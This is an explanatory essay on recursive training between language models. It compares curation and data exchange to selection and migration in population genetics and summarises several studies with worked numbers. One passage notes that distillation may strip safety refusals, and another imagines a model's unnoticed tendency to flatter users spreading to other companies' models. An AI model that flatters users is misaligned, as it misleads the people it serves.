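Most traits a developer wants are not unique to its own model. Zhao and colleagues note that in the limit of very large *K*, their condition on the reference share does not restrict *m* if the reference data include any outputs with the highest possible reward. In the two-type model, this means the trait never disappears, just as a local allele persists on an island when some immigrants carry it. Curation also amplifies the examples of the trait that the outside data supply.

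The exact level can be calculated from a formula for very large *K* in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026). The table applies this formula to Δ = 1, where the threshold without any outside supply is 0.63. The percentages are the shares of the model's outputs that have the trait at equilibrium, when training directly follows mixing.

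| Inflow share *m* | No outside data have the trait | 1% have it | 30% have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 53% | 53% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 23% | 53% |
| 0.6 | 5% | 9% | 46% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 3% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 2% | 36% |

When 1% of the outside data shows the trait, the trait no longer vanishes at any value of *m*, though it declines steeply as *m* rises. At *m* = 0.63, the model shows the trait in 6.4% of its outputs, over six times the outside rate. Curation and inflow almost cancel there, so the small amount that arrives in each generation builds up over many generations. The trait's frequency at this point is roughly the square root of the product of the outside rate and *e*^(−Δ), so cutting the outside rate a hundredfold lowers the frequency only about tenfold, to 0.6%.

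When B's rate of admitted doubt is 30%, the slope is gentle and the threshold has little practical meaning, but the trait can still fall a long way. A's filter had a curation strength of 0.1, equivalent to a reward gap of about 0.105, and a tenth of A's data came from B's model. If B's model never admitted doubt, those numbers would put A exactly at the threshold. If B's rate stays at 30%, A's rate falls from 90% and settles at about 56%, even though A curates after mixing.

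### Outside text that is nearly good enough

Real outside text also varies in how much worse it is than the best curated answers. An older model with the same equation covers this case. Dereich and Mörters (2012), in *Emergence of condensation in Kingman's model of selection and mutation*, describe a population model that J. F. C. Kingman proposed in 1978. In each generation, a share of the genes mutates, and the mutants' fitness is unrelated to their parents' fitness, as though they had come from outside. The rest reproduce in proportion to their fitness. If selection is strong enough relative to mutation, a positive fraction of the population ends up at the highest possible fitness. Physicists compare this to very cold atoms condensing into their lowest energy state.

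With the inflow share *m* in place of the mutation rate and *e*^(−gap) as fitness, Kingman's formula gives that fraction as 1 − *m* × (the average of 1/(1 − *e*^(−gap)) over the outside data). If every outside output has the same gap Δ, this is the equilibrium derived above. The parallel isn't a proof, because Dereich and Mörters assume that near-best types are rarer in the starting population than among the mutants, whereas a curated model starts with plenty of the trait. But with a finite number of output types, one can check the equilibrium directly by substituting it into the loop.

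The average makes near misses more harmful than plainly bad text. Suppose half the outside answers are confident guesses with a reward gap of 1, and the other half hedge so vaguely that their gap to a good admission of doubt is only 0.1. The threshold is then 0.17, well below the midpoint of the thresholds for each kind alone, 0.63 and 0.095. At equilibrium, the model's outputs contain about 10.5 generations' worth of the vague hedges, because curators barely notice them, but only about 1.6 generations' worth of the confident guesses, which curators remove quickly.

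### Curators who disagree

The formulas also assume that all curators share one set of rewards. Zhao and colleagues let the reward for the same output vary at random, to represent differences between people and inconsistency within one person. They found that for very large *K*, this variation affects the loop only through the average of *e*^reward.

Disagreement among curators can raise or lower the threshold, depending on how many candidates they see. Suppose half the curators value the trait with a gap of 2 and half are indifferent. The average gap is 1, but the average of *e*^gap is 4.2, so the threshold with a huge pool of candidates is 0.76, instead of the 0.63 it would be if every curator had a gap of 1. It rises because a few enthusiasts choosing from a huge pool can find a rare trait and multiply it. When curators compare only pairs, the same split lowers the threshold slightly,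 from 0.32 to 0.28, because an enthusiast can't do much more than pick the better of two.

One group of curators may dislike what another wants. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) studied a loop without outside data in which each pick follows one of two reward functions, chosen at random with fixed probabilities. If the two groups' favourite outputs are different enough, the model settles at a mixture of both, roughly in proportion to how often each group picks.

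With two output types and very large *K*, the mixture has an exact formula. Suppose a fraction *q* of the picks come from curators who prefer the trait by Δ, and the rest come from curators who prefer the other type by the same amount. The trait's share settles at (*q*(*e*^Δ + 1) − 1)/(*e*^Δ − 1) if this is between 0 and 1. If supporters make 40% of the picks, the trait's share settles at 39% when Δ is 3 and 28% when Δ is 1. If Δ is 1 and supporters make under 27% of the picks, the trait disappears. A minority with mild preferences can therefore lose its preferred trait even without outside data.

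In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the minority had less influence than its share of picks would suggest. They measured the diversity of image classes by entropy, which is 0 if every image belongs to one class and 2.3 if all ten are equally common. Entropy was 1.1 when two groups made equal numbers of picks, 0.79 with a 40–60 split, and only 0.04 with a 30–70 split, about the same as with a single group. Such losses are consistent with the formula when gaps are small, but errors in training and in the classifier could also have contributed. They also retrained GPT-2, a small language model, under two conflicting preferences about answer length. The model kept more variety in length when the two target lengths were further apart.

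Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, also showed that the average reward is no longer guaranteed to rise if some curators' rewards oppose everyone else's. It may fall, and adding real data isn't enough to prevent that.

The public can also curate after the developer has finished, by choosing which outputs to share and upvote. In *The Alignment Game* (2025), Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues modelled this as alternating choices by a model's owner and the public:

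- If the two share the same favourites, the model collapses onto those.
- If their favourites overlap, only the overlap survives.
- If they have no favourites in common, the owner's win, and the public merely decides which of them remain.

They also proved that whenever the owner and the public differ, no loop of this kind can simultaneously keep both sides' favourites, give both sides equal influence, and reach the same result from every starting point.

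The owner has the advantage in the last case because the model trains directly on the owner's picks, while the public's picks only join the dataset from which the owner later chooses. If both filtered the same text equally thoroughly before each round of training, and *K* were very large, their reward gaps would add up. A public that disliked the trait more than the owner liked it would then eliminate the trait.

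Curators' tastes may also drift towards whatever the model currently produces, as they do in the 2026 study by Wei and colleagues. Without reference data, an output with a large enough initial advantage becomes permanently dominant. When the simulated users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 generations, and an initial preference for cats made the model drift towards cats. With 90% real images in the data, all the classes stayed about equally common in both cases.

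When two types of output share no features, fully adapted curators prefer whichever type makes up more than half of what they see. If inflow pushed A's trait below half, A's own curators would start to select against it. The gradual decline would then become abrupt, as with a recessive allele, and reducing the inflow a little wouldn't bring the trait back.

### Selecting for what is already common

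Something similar can happen to a developer whose filter checks how typical a text looks instead of whether it has the trait. Riis studied this with models that choose each word based on the few words before it. Some can also look ahead, checking how a sentence might continue before choosing a word, which lets them use longer patterns. All the models publish into a shared collection of texts, from which the next generation learns.

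Riis compared two rules for what gets published. Under the "descriptive" rule, the models publish what they generate, so the collection reflects existing habits. Riis proved that every stable state under this rule is shallow, meaning that any longer patterns in the collection are ones that a short-context model would produce anyway, so looking ahead has no benefit. Under the "normative" rule, publication favours texts that meet a standard, such as correctness, that short-context writing cannot meet by itself, and the longer patterns survive.

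In a matched test with a five-word vocabulary, Riis ran both rules for 40 generations and measured how far the collection differed from what a short-context model would write. The difference fell to practically zero under the descriptive rule, but under the normative rule it levelled off at 2.57 bits, out of a theoretical maximum of 4.64.

The descriptive rule fails because it gives longer patterns no advantage over the short-context imitations that replace them. In the two-type model, the reward gap is zero, so the threshold is also zero and any inflow removes the trait. A filter that favoured common outputs would be worse, since a rare trait would then have a negative gap. If A kept the text to which a language model assigned the highest probability, it would preserve the most common habit, which after enough inflow might be B's.

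Selecting for something other than the trait can also have side effects. When Riis trained a three-word model on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction and kept only continuations that the model could easily extend, it wrote for longer without falling back on shorter contexts, but its text became more repetitive.

### What the thresholds assume

The threshold formulas assume that there are only two kinds of output, that samples are very large, and that the reward gap, inflow share and outside source never change. They also assume that each generation learns only from new picks and outside data, not from older curated examples. Most importantly, they assume perfect learning, as in the example of the two chatbots, so a model shows a trait exactly as often as its training data do.

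Riis proved that perfect training on next-word prediction recovers the word probabilities in the data if the model is flexible enough to represent them, and otherwise finds the closest match it can. Real training is imperfect, and even a small error matters when curation is weak. If each new model shows a rare trait 5% less often than its data do and *K* is very large, the threshold for Δ = 1 falls only from 0.63 to 0.61, but the threshold for Δ = 0.1 halves to 0.048. With a 10% shortfall, a trait with Δ = 0.1 disappears even without any inflow. Gilestro found that a network that exaggerated common items needed about 10% real data, while a model that copied exactly needed 5%.

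The formulas assume that a model samples, giving each kind of answer as often as it has learned to. Riis points out that a model that always gives its most probable answer behaves quite differently, because tiny changes in the data can flip what it publishes. With two kinds of answer, such a model shows the trait either always or never. A model that starts with the trait keeps it as long as less than half its data come from outside, however weak the curation. Once it has lost the trait, its curators have no examples of it left to pick.

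The inflow share is also unlikely to stay constant, since developers change their data sources with every model. *Kingman's model with random mutation probabilities* (2020) describes a version in which the corresponding share varies at random between generations. The population still approaches a stable long-run distribution, whatever its starting point, but there is no general way to tell whether the fittest type will keep a lasting share. For two types and very large *K*, the condition is simple because a rare trait's growth over many generations is the product of its growth in each one. If *m* stayed at 0.6, below the threshold of 0.63 for Δ = 1, the trait would settle at a 5% share. If *m* instead alternates between 0.4 and 0.8, its average is still 0.6, but the trait's share shrinks by about 11% over each pair of generations and the trait eventually disappears.

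## What changes when data flow mostly one way?

A developer usually sends text out as well as taking it in, unlike the island in the continent-island model. So some of the text that reaches A from B's model will carry A's own habits back. How much this helps A depends on how much text flows in each direction.

### Two populations with opposite preferences

Suppose B's staff now prefer confident guesses and select against admissions of doubt. Let *p*₁ be the share of A's outputs that admit doubt, *s*₁ the strength of A's curation, and *m*₁ the share of A's training data that B's model wrote. For B, the same quantities are *p*₂, *s*₂ and *m*₂, with *s*₂ working against the trait. If selection and inflow are weak and the trait is rare in both models, one generation changes the two shares as follows:

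change in *p*₁ = *s*₁*p*₁ − *m*₁*p*₁ + *m*₁*p*₂

change in *p*₂ = −*s*₂*p*₂ − *m*₂*p*₂ + *m*₂*p*₁

The last term in each line is the part of the trait that arrives from the other side. On the borderline between spreading and dying out, both changes are zero. The second line then gives *p*₂ = *p*₁ × *m*₂/(*s*₂ + *m*₂), and substituting this into the first gives *s*₁ = *m*₁ × *s*₂/(*s*₂ + *m*₂). The trait persists if *s*₁ is larger than this, or equivalently if *m*₁/*s*₁ < 1 + *m*₂/*s*₂.

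By the same argument, B's confident guesses persist if *m*₂/*s*₂ < 1 + *m*₁/*s*₁. Both traits therefore persist if *m*₁/*s*₁ and *m*₂/*s*₂ differ by less than 1. Akerman and Bürger (2013), in *The consequences of gene flow for local adaptation and differentiation*, give this condition for two populations that exchange migrants. When *m*₂ is zero, the condition reduces to the one-way threshold, *m*₁ < *s*₁.

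Suppose *s*₁ = *s*₂ = 0.1 and *m*₁ = 0.15. If no data flows back to B, the ratios are 1.5 and 0, and A loses its trait. If *m*₂ is 0.06, the ratios are 1.5 and 0.6, and the trait persists. B's text now contains about 38 admissions of doubt for every 100 in the same amount of A's text, so it dilutes the trait less than text with no such admissions would. The effect is the same as if A took 9.4% of its data from a source without the trait, which is just under the limit of 10%.

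The return flow only narrowly saves the trait. Akerman and Bürger's formula for the equilibrium puts the trait at 7% of A's outputs and 3% of B's. Calculating generation by generation, without assuming that the forces are weak, gives about 3% and 1%, and the smallest *m*₂ at which the trait survives rises from 0.05 to 0.056. A smaller return flow still slows the loss. At *m*₂ = 0.04, a rare trait's frequency halves roughly every hundred generations, compared with every dozen or so when nothing flows back.

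### Persisting without staying distinct

When exchange and selection are equally strong on both sides, the two ratios are equal, so neither trait disappears, but the populations may end up nearly identical. The table applies Akerman and Bürger's formula to *s*₁ = *s*₂ = 0.1.

| A's inflow *m*₁ | B's inflow *m*₂ | A's outputs that admit doubt | B's outputs that admit doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 91% | 9% |
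| 0.05 | 0.05 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 58% | 42% |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 32% | 18% |
| 0.15 | 0.06 | 7% | 3% |
| 0.15 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 0.25 | 100% | 100% |

In the third row, both preferences survive, but a user would struggle to tell the two chatbots apart. Someone who checked only whether A still had its trait would miss most of what A had lost.

From the third row to the sixth, A's inflow and curation stay the same, but its trait falls from 58% to zero because B takes in less of A's text. In the last row, B takes in so much of A's text that B's own preferred trait disappears. *The role of asymmetric migration on local adaptation* explains the difference by where each type of gene spends its time. When migration rises equally in both directions, both types spend more time where selection disfavours them. When it rises more in one direction, both types spend more time in the same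 place, which helps the type favoured there and hurts the other.

The harm is lopsided as well. Akerman and Bürger point out that when strong migration makes one population's type universal, that population's migration load vanishes while the other's becomes very high. In the last row of the table, B's model gives only the kind of answer B's staff dislike, and they can't change that through curation because they have no other answers to pick from.

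### Large and small populations

The same number of migrants can produce very different values of *m*. If 100 fish swim each way between a lake with 10,000 fish and a stream with 500, newcomers make up 1% of the lake's population and 20% of the stream's.

*Hybridization but Minimal Introgression* reports such a case in stickleback, small fish that have adapted differently to a lake and to the stream running into it. Its simulations matched the genetic data best when the lake population was 28 times the size of each stream group and about 9% of fish moved between neighbouring groups per generation. In those simulations, lake migrants dominated the group nearest the lake, while the groups at the far end of the stream remained well adapted. Lake genes had to pass through several groups to get that far, and selection could remove them in each one. The match wasn't perfect, because the real stream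 had lake migrants at sites farther up, which the simulated fish could not reach directly from the lake.

Population size can also respond to adaptation. Szép, Sachdeva and Barton (2021), in *Polygenic local adaptation in metapopulations*, modelled many islands of two habitat types, one of them rare, where poorly adapted populations shrink. A smaller population sends out fewer migrants, and the same number of arrivals makes up a larger share of it, so it becomes less adapted and shrinks further. Traits that depended on more genes were harder to keep in the rare habitat, because small losses at many genes added up to a large drop in population size. The model leaves out the protection that many genes can give each other, which has the opposite effect.

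A developer with a fixed quota of data could get into a similar spiral, even though bad contents don't make a training set smaller. If fewer of A's own outputs passed the filter, the developer would need more outside text to fill the quota. That would raise *m*₁, and even fewer of the next model's outputs would pass.

Ecologists call a population a *sink* if it would die out without immigrants, and the population that supplies them a *source*. In *Establishment in a new habitat by polygenic adaptation*, Barton and Etheridge (2017) asked when a sink can become self-sustaining. In one of their examples, a lone migrant leaves an average of 0.62 surviving offspring, and its line has a 0.00012 probability of becoming established. If migrants keep coming, one line eventually succeeds. While migration is rare, doubling it halves the expected wait. Above a threshold, more migration lengthens the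 wait exponentially, because residents keep mating with newcomers, which pulls their offspring back towards the source's average.

A small developer that trains its model on a larger company's outputs is in a similar position. That text helps the developer get started, but if it keeps adding more of the same text, its own preferences may never become established in the model. Once the developer produces enough good text of its own, the outside share of the training data falls and its preferences become easier to maintain. Barton and Etheridge describe the same feedback in growing populations.

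Some inflow can also help. Tomasini and Peischl (2018), in *Establishment of Locally Adapted Mutations Under Divergent Selection*, calculated the chance that a new mutation useful in only one of two populations becomes established, including when gene flow or population sizes are unequal. If the mutation first appears where it is harmful, its chance is highest at an intermediate migration rate, because without migration it never reaches the population where it is useful, and with a lot of migration its descendants keep moving back. With selection of strength 0.1 in both populations, the chance is zero without migration, about 4% when a tenth of each population migrates, and about 3% when a fifth does. Similarly, a useful habit that arose by accident in B's model could spread in A's only if A took in some of B's text.

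### Farmed salmon in wild rivers

Norwegian fish farms hold about 450 million Atlantic salmon, roughly a thousand for every wild one. Some farmed fish escape and breed in rivers. *Genetic Markers for Tracing Introgression of Farmed Atlantic Salmon* calls this the best-documented case of farmed animals or crops passing genes to wild relatives. Farmers breed from their own stock, so very few genes flow back, and *m*₂ is close to zero for a wild population.

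Farmed salmon have been through about 13 generations of selection for fast growth and other commercial traits. *Introgression from farmed escapees affects the full life cycle* (Bolstad, Karlsson and colleagues, 2021) summarises a survey of 239 wild populations in Norway. Farmed ancestry averaged between 10% and more than 50% in 68 of them, while 80 had no detectable change.

To see how farmed genes affect wild salmon, Bolstad and colleagues examined the scales of 6,926 adult salmon from 105 rivers, because scales record a fish's growth much as tree rings do. They estimated that a genetically wild fish in an average river has a 22% chance of leaving for the sea at age two, compared with 50% for a genetically farmed one. Farmed ancestry also lowered the age of maturity by about 0.3 years in females and 0.4 in males, though the estimate for females is uncertain. But the average frequencies of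 variants hardly changed at two genes with large effects on the age of maturity. Farmed and wild fish already had similar frequencies of these variants, and inflow can change a population only where the newcomers differ from the residents.

Natural selection in the rivers does work against the farmed genes. Wacker, Aronsen and colleagues (2021), in *Selection against individuals from genetic introgression of escaped farmed salmon*, followed young fish in a northern Norwegian river that had been receiving escapees for about four generations. Between the year of hatching and age two, farmed ancestry fell by 64% among fish hatched in 2011 and by 37% among those hatched in 2013. Despite these large declines, farmed ancestry was still present after 20 years of inflow.

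### One dominant supplier among eight models

The closest experiment with language models varied how much of a shared training pool one model wrote. Liu and Han (2026), in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, used eight open models of one to three billion parameters from six organisations. In each of five generations, all eight models continued short prompts taken from human text. Liu and Han mixed the continuations into a pool of 2,100 texts, then fine-tuned each model's original weights on the whole pool.

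When the models contributed equally, each wrote 12.5% of the pool. In other versions, Microsoft's Phi-2 wrote 28%, 50% or 90%, and the other seven shared the rest. Liu and Han chose Phi-2 because its text differed most from the others' at the start, which would make any pull towards it easy to see. They ran each of these versions twice to see how much runs differ by chance.

All eight models changed in the same direction. With equal shares, common words such as "the" and "of" fell from 211 to 78 per thousand words, and the remaining words got longer. Liu and Han call this drift, but unlike genetic drift, it was systematic. They traced the loss of common words to their sampling settings, which penalised each model for reusing a word. Without the penalties, common words became more frequent and the models began to repeat themselves.

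Liu and Han compared versions by measuring distances between writing styles, using a separate model that turns text into a list of numbers. They then split the gap between each version and the equal-share version into delay, meaning that the models were following the same route but had not got as far, and departure from that route.

| Phi-2's share of the pool | Generations behind the equal-share version after five | Delay as a share of the extra gap |
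|---|---|---|
| 28% | 0.1 and 0.7 | 20% and 43% |
| 50% | 0.8 and 1.3 | 54% and 57% |
| 90% | 2.7 and 2.5 | 72% and 64% |

The two figures in each cell come from the two runs. The 28% version was hardly distinguishable from chance in one of them.

Increasing Phi-2's share of the pool never brought the other seven models closer to its text than equal shares did, and at 90% they ended up farther away. With equal shares, Phi-2 also changed, and its average distance from the others fell by about half. At 90%, Phi-2 learned mostly from its own writing and changed less than half as much, and a pool full of its nearly unchanged text limited how far the others moved. At that share, they did move more towards Phi-2 than towards any other model, but a second distance measure did not confirm this.

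The group's pace also depended on which model was the main supplier. When SmolLM2 wrote half the pool, the group slowed less than under Phi-2, and in one run it hardly slowed at all. When Qwen3-1.7B wrote half, the group kept pace or moved slightly ahead. Liu and Han think that a dominant supplier passes on its own pace, though they had only three suppliers to compare. In the version where Phi-2 wrote half the pool, replacing a quarter of the pool with human writing reduced the change by 20%, and replacing half reduced it by 42%.

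These results conflict with the assumption that a model copies its training data exactly. If it did, one generation of training on a pool that was 90% Phi-2's text would have made all eight models write much like Phi-2. One reason they didn't is that training was light, with a single pass over 2,100 texts of at most 128 tokens each. Another is that every model restarted from its original weights each generation, so a supplier's influence could not build up in them. Liu and Han suggest that heavier training, or training that continued from the previous generation's weights, might make the other models more like the supplier.

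They also measured style and applied no curation, although a filter discarded very repetitive texts. In the two-population model's terms, they varied *m* while *s* was zero. The experiment therefore can't show whether a curated trait survives a dominant supplier, but it does show that a supplier's share of the data predicts its influence poorly, at least when training is light.

### Who trains on whose outputs

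Distillation usually runs from stronger models to weaker ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that leading laboratories also distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. In the same statement, Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers of distilling Claude. If the accusation is right, they received more text from Claude than anyone has alleged Anthropic received from their models.

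A broader Reuters review has since found Chinese developers training smaller systems on the outputs of American models, but how common this is and how much it matters remain uncertain, according to News Made Clear's *Chinese developers use US AI models to train domestic systems, Reuters reports* (2026). Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, thinks American companies can probably block direct collection, but that conversations bought from third parties are much harder to control.

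Some influence also flows in the other direction. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on open Chinese models. Starting from another company's weights differs from training on its model's text because the developer begins with all of that model's habits and has to curate from there. OpenAI's use of unnamed third-party models for synthetic data may be another return route, but outsiders can't tell where that text came from without the models' names.

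It is less clear whether a model trained on another model's text also learns its safety behaviour. Plushcap's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* summarises Anthropic's warning that copying may strip out critical safeguards. The warning is not a measurement of a copied model, but it is plausible. A student learns from the answers its developer collected, and most of the alleged collection targeted coding and tool use. Few such exchanges would include a refusal to help with a weapon or an admission of doubt about a medical question. The student could therefore become much more capable while learning little about when to refuse. A student trained on ordinary conversations would pick up more of the teacher's refusals and hedges, unless its developer filtered them out.

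The inflow share therefore depends on the trait. If A's model wrote 10% of B's training data but almost none of the answers to hard questions in that data, *m*₂ is 0.1 for coding style and close to zero for admitting doubt.

### What a net exporter gains

Suppose A supplies 15% of B's data (*m*₂ = 0.15) and B supplies 5% of A's (*m*₁ = 0.05). If neither developer curates for a trait, the two models converge on a weighted average of their starting rates. In Akerman and Bürger's formula, each model's weight is proportional to the share of the other's data that it supplies, so A's weight is three quarters. If A starts at 90% and B at 30%, both end at 75%, compared with 60% if the flows were equal.

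Curation increases the advantage if the other side has no preference, as in the original example. There, A's rate settled at 56% if B's stayed at 30%. If B's model also takes a tenth of its training data from A's, A's rate falls to about 76% after seven or eight generations and then recovers. After about 35 generations, A's rate is back at 90% and B's is at 84%, and both continue towards 100%. At one new model a year, getting back to 90% would take about 35 years, so in practice A would mostly notice the initial fall.

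An opposing preference at B limits the effect. With the same flows and the same filter at A, B's confident guesses die out if B's curation strength is below about 0.05. Above that, both traits persist, and A's rate is 62% when A and B curate equally strongly. Strong curation and a large export share can therefore partly substitute for each other. When exchange is strong compared with selection, A's trait is favored if *s*₁ × *m*₂ is larger than *s*₂ × *m*₁.

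Exporting text protects A's trait only if A takes in text from models that were trained on those exports. If A supplies B but takes its outside data from C, whose model is never trained on A's text, the one-way threshold applies to A however much it exports. A developer that takes in no outside text keeps its trait whether or not it exports.

Companies have commercial and security reasons to stop others from training on their models' outputs, but blocking this distillation also lowers *m*₂. In the worked example, a drop from 0.06 to 0.04 would make A's trait slowly disappear instead of persisting. The size of any real effect is unknown, and Liu and Han's results suggest that even a supplier of most of the pool may not draw other models towards it.

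A net exporter also spreads unintended habits. If A's model has a fault that its staff haven't noticed, such as a tendency to flatter users, the fault spreads with the same three-quarters weight as any other uncurated trait. A's staff might then check other companies' chatbots to see what is normal and find that they flatter users too.

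## What happens in experiments when models train on each other's outputs?

The evidence so far on whose habits spread comes mostly from equations, and the experiment with eight language models had no curation. Most other experiments in which models train on each other's outputs over many generations also leave out curation, which isolates the effect of the exchange. But in one study, two models had curators with conflicting preferences, and curating one model's data more heavily could make its outputs worse by its own curators' standard.

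### Exchange without curation

In Vu and colleagues' workflow, each developer trains on the shared pool of model outputs, its own private data, and public data that all the developers have. The pool makes up a share α of the training data, and private data makes up a share β of the rest. The developers reuse the same private and public data at every update.

Reusing the original data limits how far a trait can fall. In the first example of the two chatbots, where α was a fifth, the exchange lowered A's rate of admitted doubt from 90% to 84% and raised B's from 30% to 36%. If the rest of each developer's training data stays the same in every generation, the rates stay at those levels. The gap between the models shrinks from 60 points to 48, which is 1 − α of its original size. As long as α is below 1, some gap remains, so the exchange doesn't erase either developer's preference.

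For their mathematical analysis, Vu and colleagues replaced the language models with linear regressions, which predict a number from a weighted sum of inputs. If *θ*ₜ lists the weights that all the developers have estimated by generation *t*, the update has this form:

*θ*ₜ = *Px* + *Qθ*ₜ₋₁ + noise

Here *x* holds the estimates from the original data. The matrices *P* and *Q* determine how much each model takes from the original data and from the previous generation. The models settle if the *spectral radius* of *Q* is below 1. The spectral radius is the factor by which the most persistent disturbance eventually grows or shrinks each time *Q* is applied. Vu and colleagues proved that this condition holds for every α below 1 if the inputs behind the generated data resemble the original ones. At α = 1, each generation adds its random errors to those of the last, and the models never settle.

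At first, a model's estimate depends only on the public data and its own developer's private data. Once the models have trained on each other's outputs, each estimate also depends on the other developers' private data, even though nobody has shared them. This can correct errors, and all the models may together reach the right answer even if some developers' data are too narrow to determine it. But the training also makes their estimates more similar, which is called homogenization.

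Vu and colleagues looked for both effects in three copies of OPT-350m, a small language model from Facebook. They fine-tuned one copy on physics, chemistry and biology questions, another on primary-school mathematics and the third on primary-school science. They ran 15 generations of exchange, each with 12,500 training examples, and set α and β to 0, 0.5 or 1. They measured the loss on each task, which is lower when a model gives the correct answer a higher probability.

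Without exchange, a model had a loss of around 3 on another model's task, while the specialist in that task had a loss of around 2. With α at 0.5, both had a loss of around 2, so the non-specialist's probability for a typical word of the correct answer rose from about 5% to 14%. This improvement also made the models more alike, because the non-specialist caught up with the specialist.

The models wrote their share of the pool by completing prompts from the private datasets, so the pool probably exposed each model to the others' questions as well as their answers. That would make improvement easier. Equal scores on school questions also don't show that the models adopted each other's habits, such as how readily they express uncertainty.

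Exchange can also reduce the variety within each model. *Convergence Dynamics and Stabilization Strategies of Co-Evolving Generative Models* (Gao and Li, 2025) analyses a text model that picks captions from a fixed list and an image model that draws a picture for each caption. Each model's outputs influence the other's training. Without outside data, both lose variety, and each loss speeds up the other. If the text model learns from *N* samples per update, it loses on average at most 1/*N* of its variety each time. Genetic drift removes variation at exactly this maximum rate in a population with *N* gene copies. As the pictures for each caption become more uniform, the rate at which the text model loses variety approaches this maximum. Gao and Li proved that adding random outside texts and pictures prevents the collapse, much as immigration restores lost alleles.

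### Networks of models

Developers don't all draw equally on one pool of data, so *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) represents models as nodes in a directed graph. An arrow from model *j* to model *i* means that *i* trains on *j*'s outputs, and the weight *w*ᵢⱼ is the share of *i*'s synthetic data that comes from *j*. A model can also train on its own outputs. Each model has its own fixed set of real data. Synthetic data have weight λ relative to real data, so they make up λ/(1 + λ) of the mix.

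A small change in one model could grow as it passes through such a network. This depends partly on the arrows and partly on how strongly each model responds to a change in its synthetic data. Wei and colleagues call the strength of this response the local amplification factor, *b*ᵢ for model *i*. It is small when λ is small or when the real data determine the model sharply. They combined the two influences in a matrix *D* with entries *b*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ, and proved that a network at rest returns to rest after a small disturbance if

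ρ(*D*) < 1

where ρ is the spectral radius. The condition limits every loop in the network. For example, if A's text reaches B, B's reaches C and C's returns to A, the product of the three entries along the loop must be below 1. One strong loop can violate the condition however weak the other links are.

Wei and colleagues studied a network of four nodes that they could solve exactly, in which one node responded 1.8 times as strongly to synthetic data as the other three. On its own, this node became unstable once synthetic data made up more than 56% of its mix. When the researchers linked the nodes weakly in a ring, the whole network stayed stable up to about 83%, because the sensitive node now learned partly from steadier ones. The condition guaranteed stability only up to 71%, so a network that fails it may still be stable.

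A stable network is not necessarily a good one for its developers, since the models may settle on outputs that some of them don't want. Wei and colleagues also calculated how different the models remain once they settle. If every link is equally strong in both directions, all the models use the same λ, and they reproduce their training mix on average, then

remaining diversity ≤ original diversity / (1 + λμ₂)²

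Diversity is the variance between the models, measured on their real data at the start and on their outputs at the end. The number μ₂ is the network's *algebraic connectivity*, which is close to zero if the network consists of groups with only weak links between them.

When four models each take half their data from model outputs, λ is 1. If each draws equally on all four, μ₂ is 1 and a quarter of the original variance remains. If 90% of each model's synthetic data is its own and the rest comes equally from the other three, μ₂ is about 0.13 and 78% of the variance remains. For A and B in the earlier pool example, λ is 0.25 and μ₂ is 1, so 64% remains. This matches the fall in their gap from 60 points to 48, because variance scales with the square of the gap and 0.8² is 0.64.

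Wei and colleagues tested these predictions on CIFAR-10 pictures and on an 8-Gaussian dataset, which consists of points scattered around eight centres. For CIFAR-10, they used four image generators of different designs. In each round, every generator made 10,000 pictures and then trained on 10,000 pictures, some of them real. When all four had the same real data, picture quality fell in every network as the synthetic share rose. Shorter loops reduced the damage with CIFAR-10 but could speed up instability with the 8-Gaussian data. Which models are in the strongest loop seems to matter more than how long the loop is.

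To test diversity, Wei and colleagues gave one generator real pictures from all ten classes, a second only cats and deer, a third only dogs and frogs, and a fourth only horses, ships and trucks. They compared the generators' outputs using an image-recognition network. Linked generators produced more similar pictures when a higher share of their training data was synthetic. When two groups of generators had the same links, diversity fell faster in the group with stronger exchange. The eight-centre tests gave similar results.

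Generators that trained only on their own outputs stayed different from each other, but mostly because they deteriorated in different ways. A measured difference between models can therefore come from errors rather than from anything a developer wanted to keep. Wei and colleagues averaged the eight-centre results over three runs, but they did not average the picture results because each run took a lot of computation, so small differences between the picture networks could be chance.

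### Two models with different curators

Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) added curators to this setup in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*. Ferbach and colleagues had shown that curation raises the reward of a model that trains on its own outputs. Zhang and colleagues asked whether this remains true when two models also train on each other's outputs. Each model in their analysis learns from a mix of real data, uncurated model outputs and curated model outputs, and has its own reward function, which may conflict with the other's. They define a model's alignment as the average reward that its own reward function gives its outputs on a fixed set of test inputs.

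They first proved that the two models settle if the share of real data is high enough. They then calculated how the resting point changes if one developer, say A, adds a little curated data and leaves the other data sources alone. The effect on the alignment of A's own model is the *self-influence*, and the effect on B's is the *cross-influence*. If *h* is the curated share of A's data, the self-influence per unit of *h* is

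*g* · *Su* / (1 − *h*)

The vector *u* is the direction in which the curated data alone would push A's model, and *g* is the direction that would raise that model's reward fastest. The matrix *S* describes how the push changes as its effects pass back and forth between A's and B's models over successive generations. More curation improves alignment if the final direction, *Su*, is less than 90° from *g*, and reduces it if the angle is more than 90°.

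When a model trains without exchange and its curators select directly for the reward, *u* and *g* point in almost the same direction, and more curation helps. With exchange, A's curated data may include outputs from B's model, so *u* may point away from what A's curators want. Even if *u* points roughly the right way, *S* can reverse its direction. The formula for the cross-influence is similar, but it uses B's reward direction instead of A's and adds a matrix that converts a push on A's model into a push on B's.

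### Can helpful curation lower alignment?

Zhang and colleagues gave an example, with a text model and an image model, in which *S* reverses the effect of good curation. Two numbers describe each model. The text model's reward is its first number, so *g* = (1, 0). Curated captions push the text model in the direction *u* = (1, −1), which is 45° from *g*, so their immediate effect is to raise the reward.

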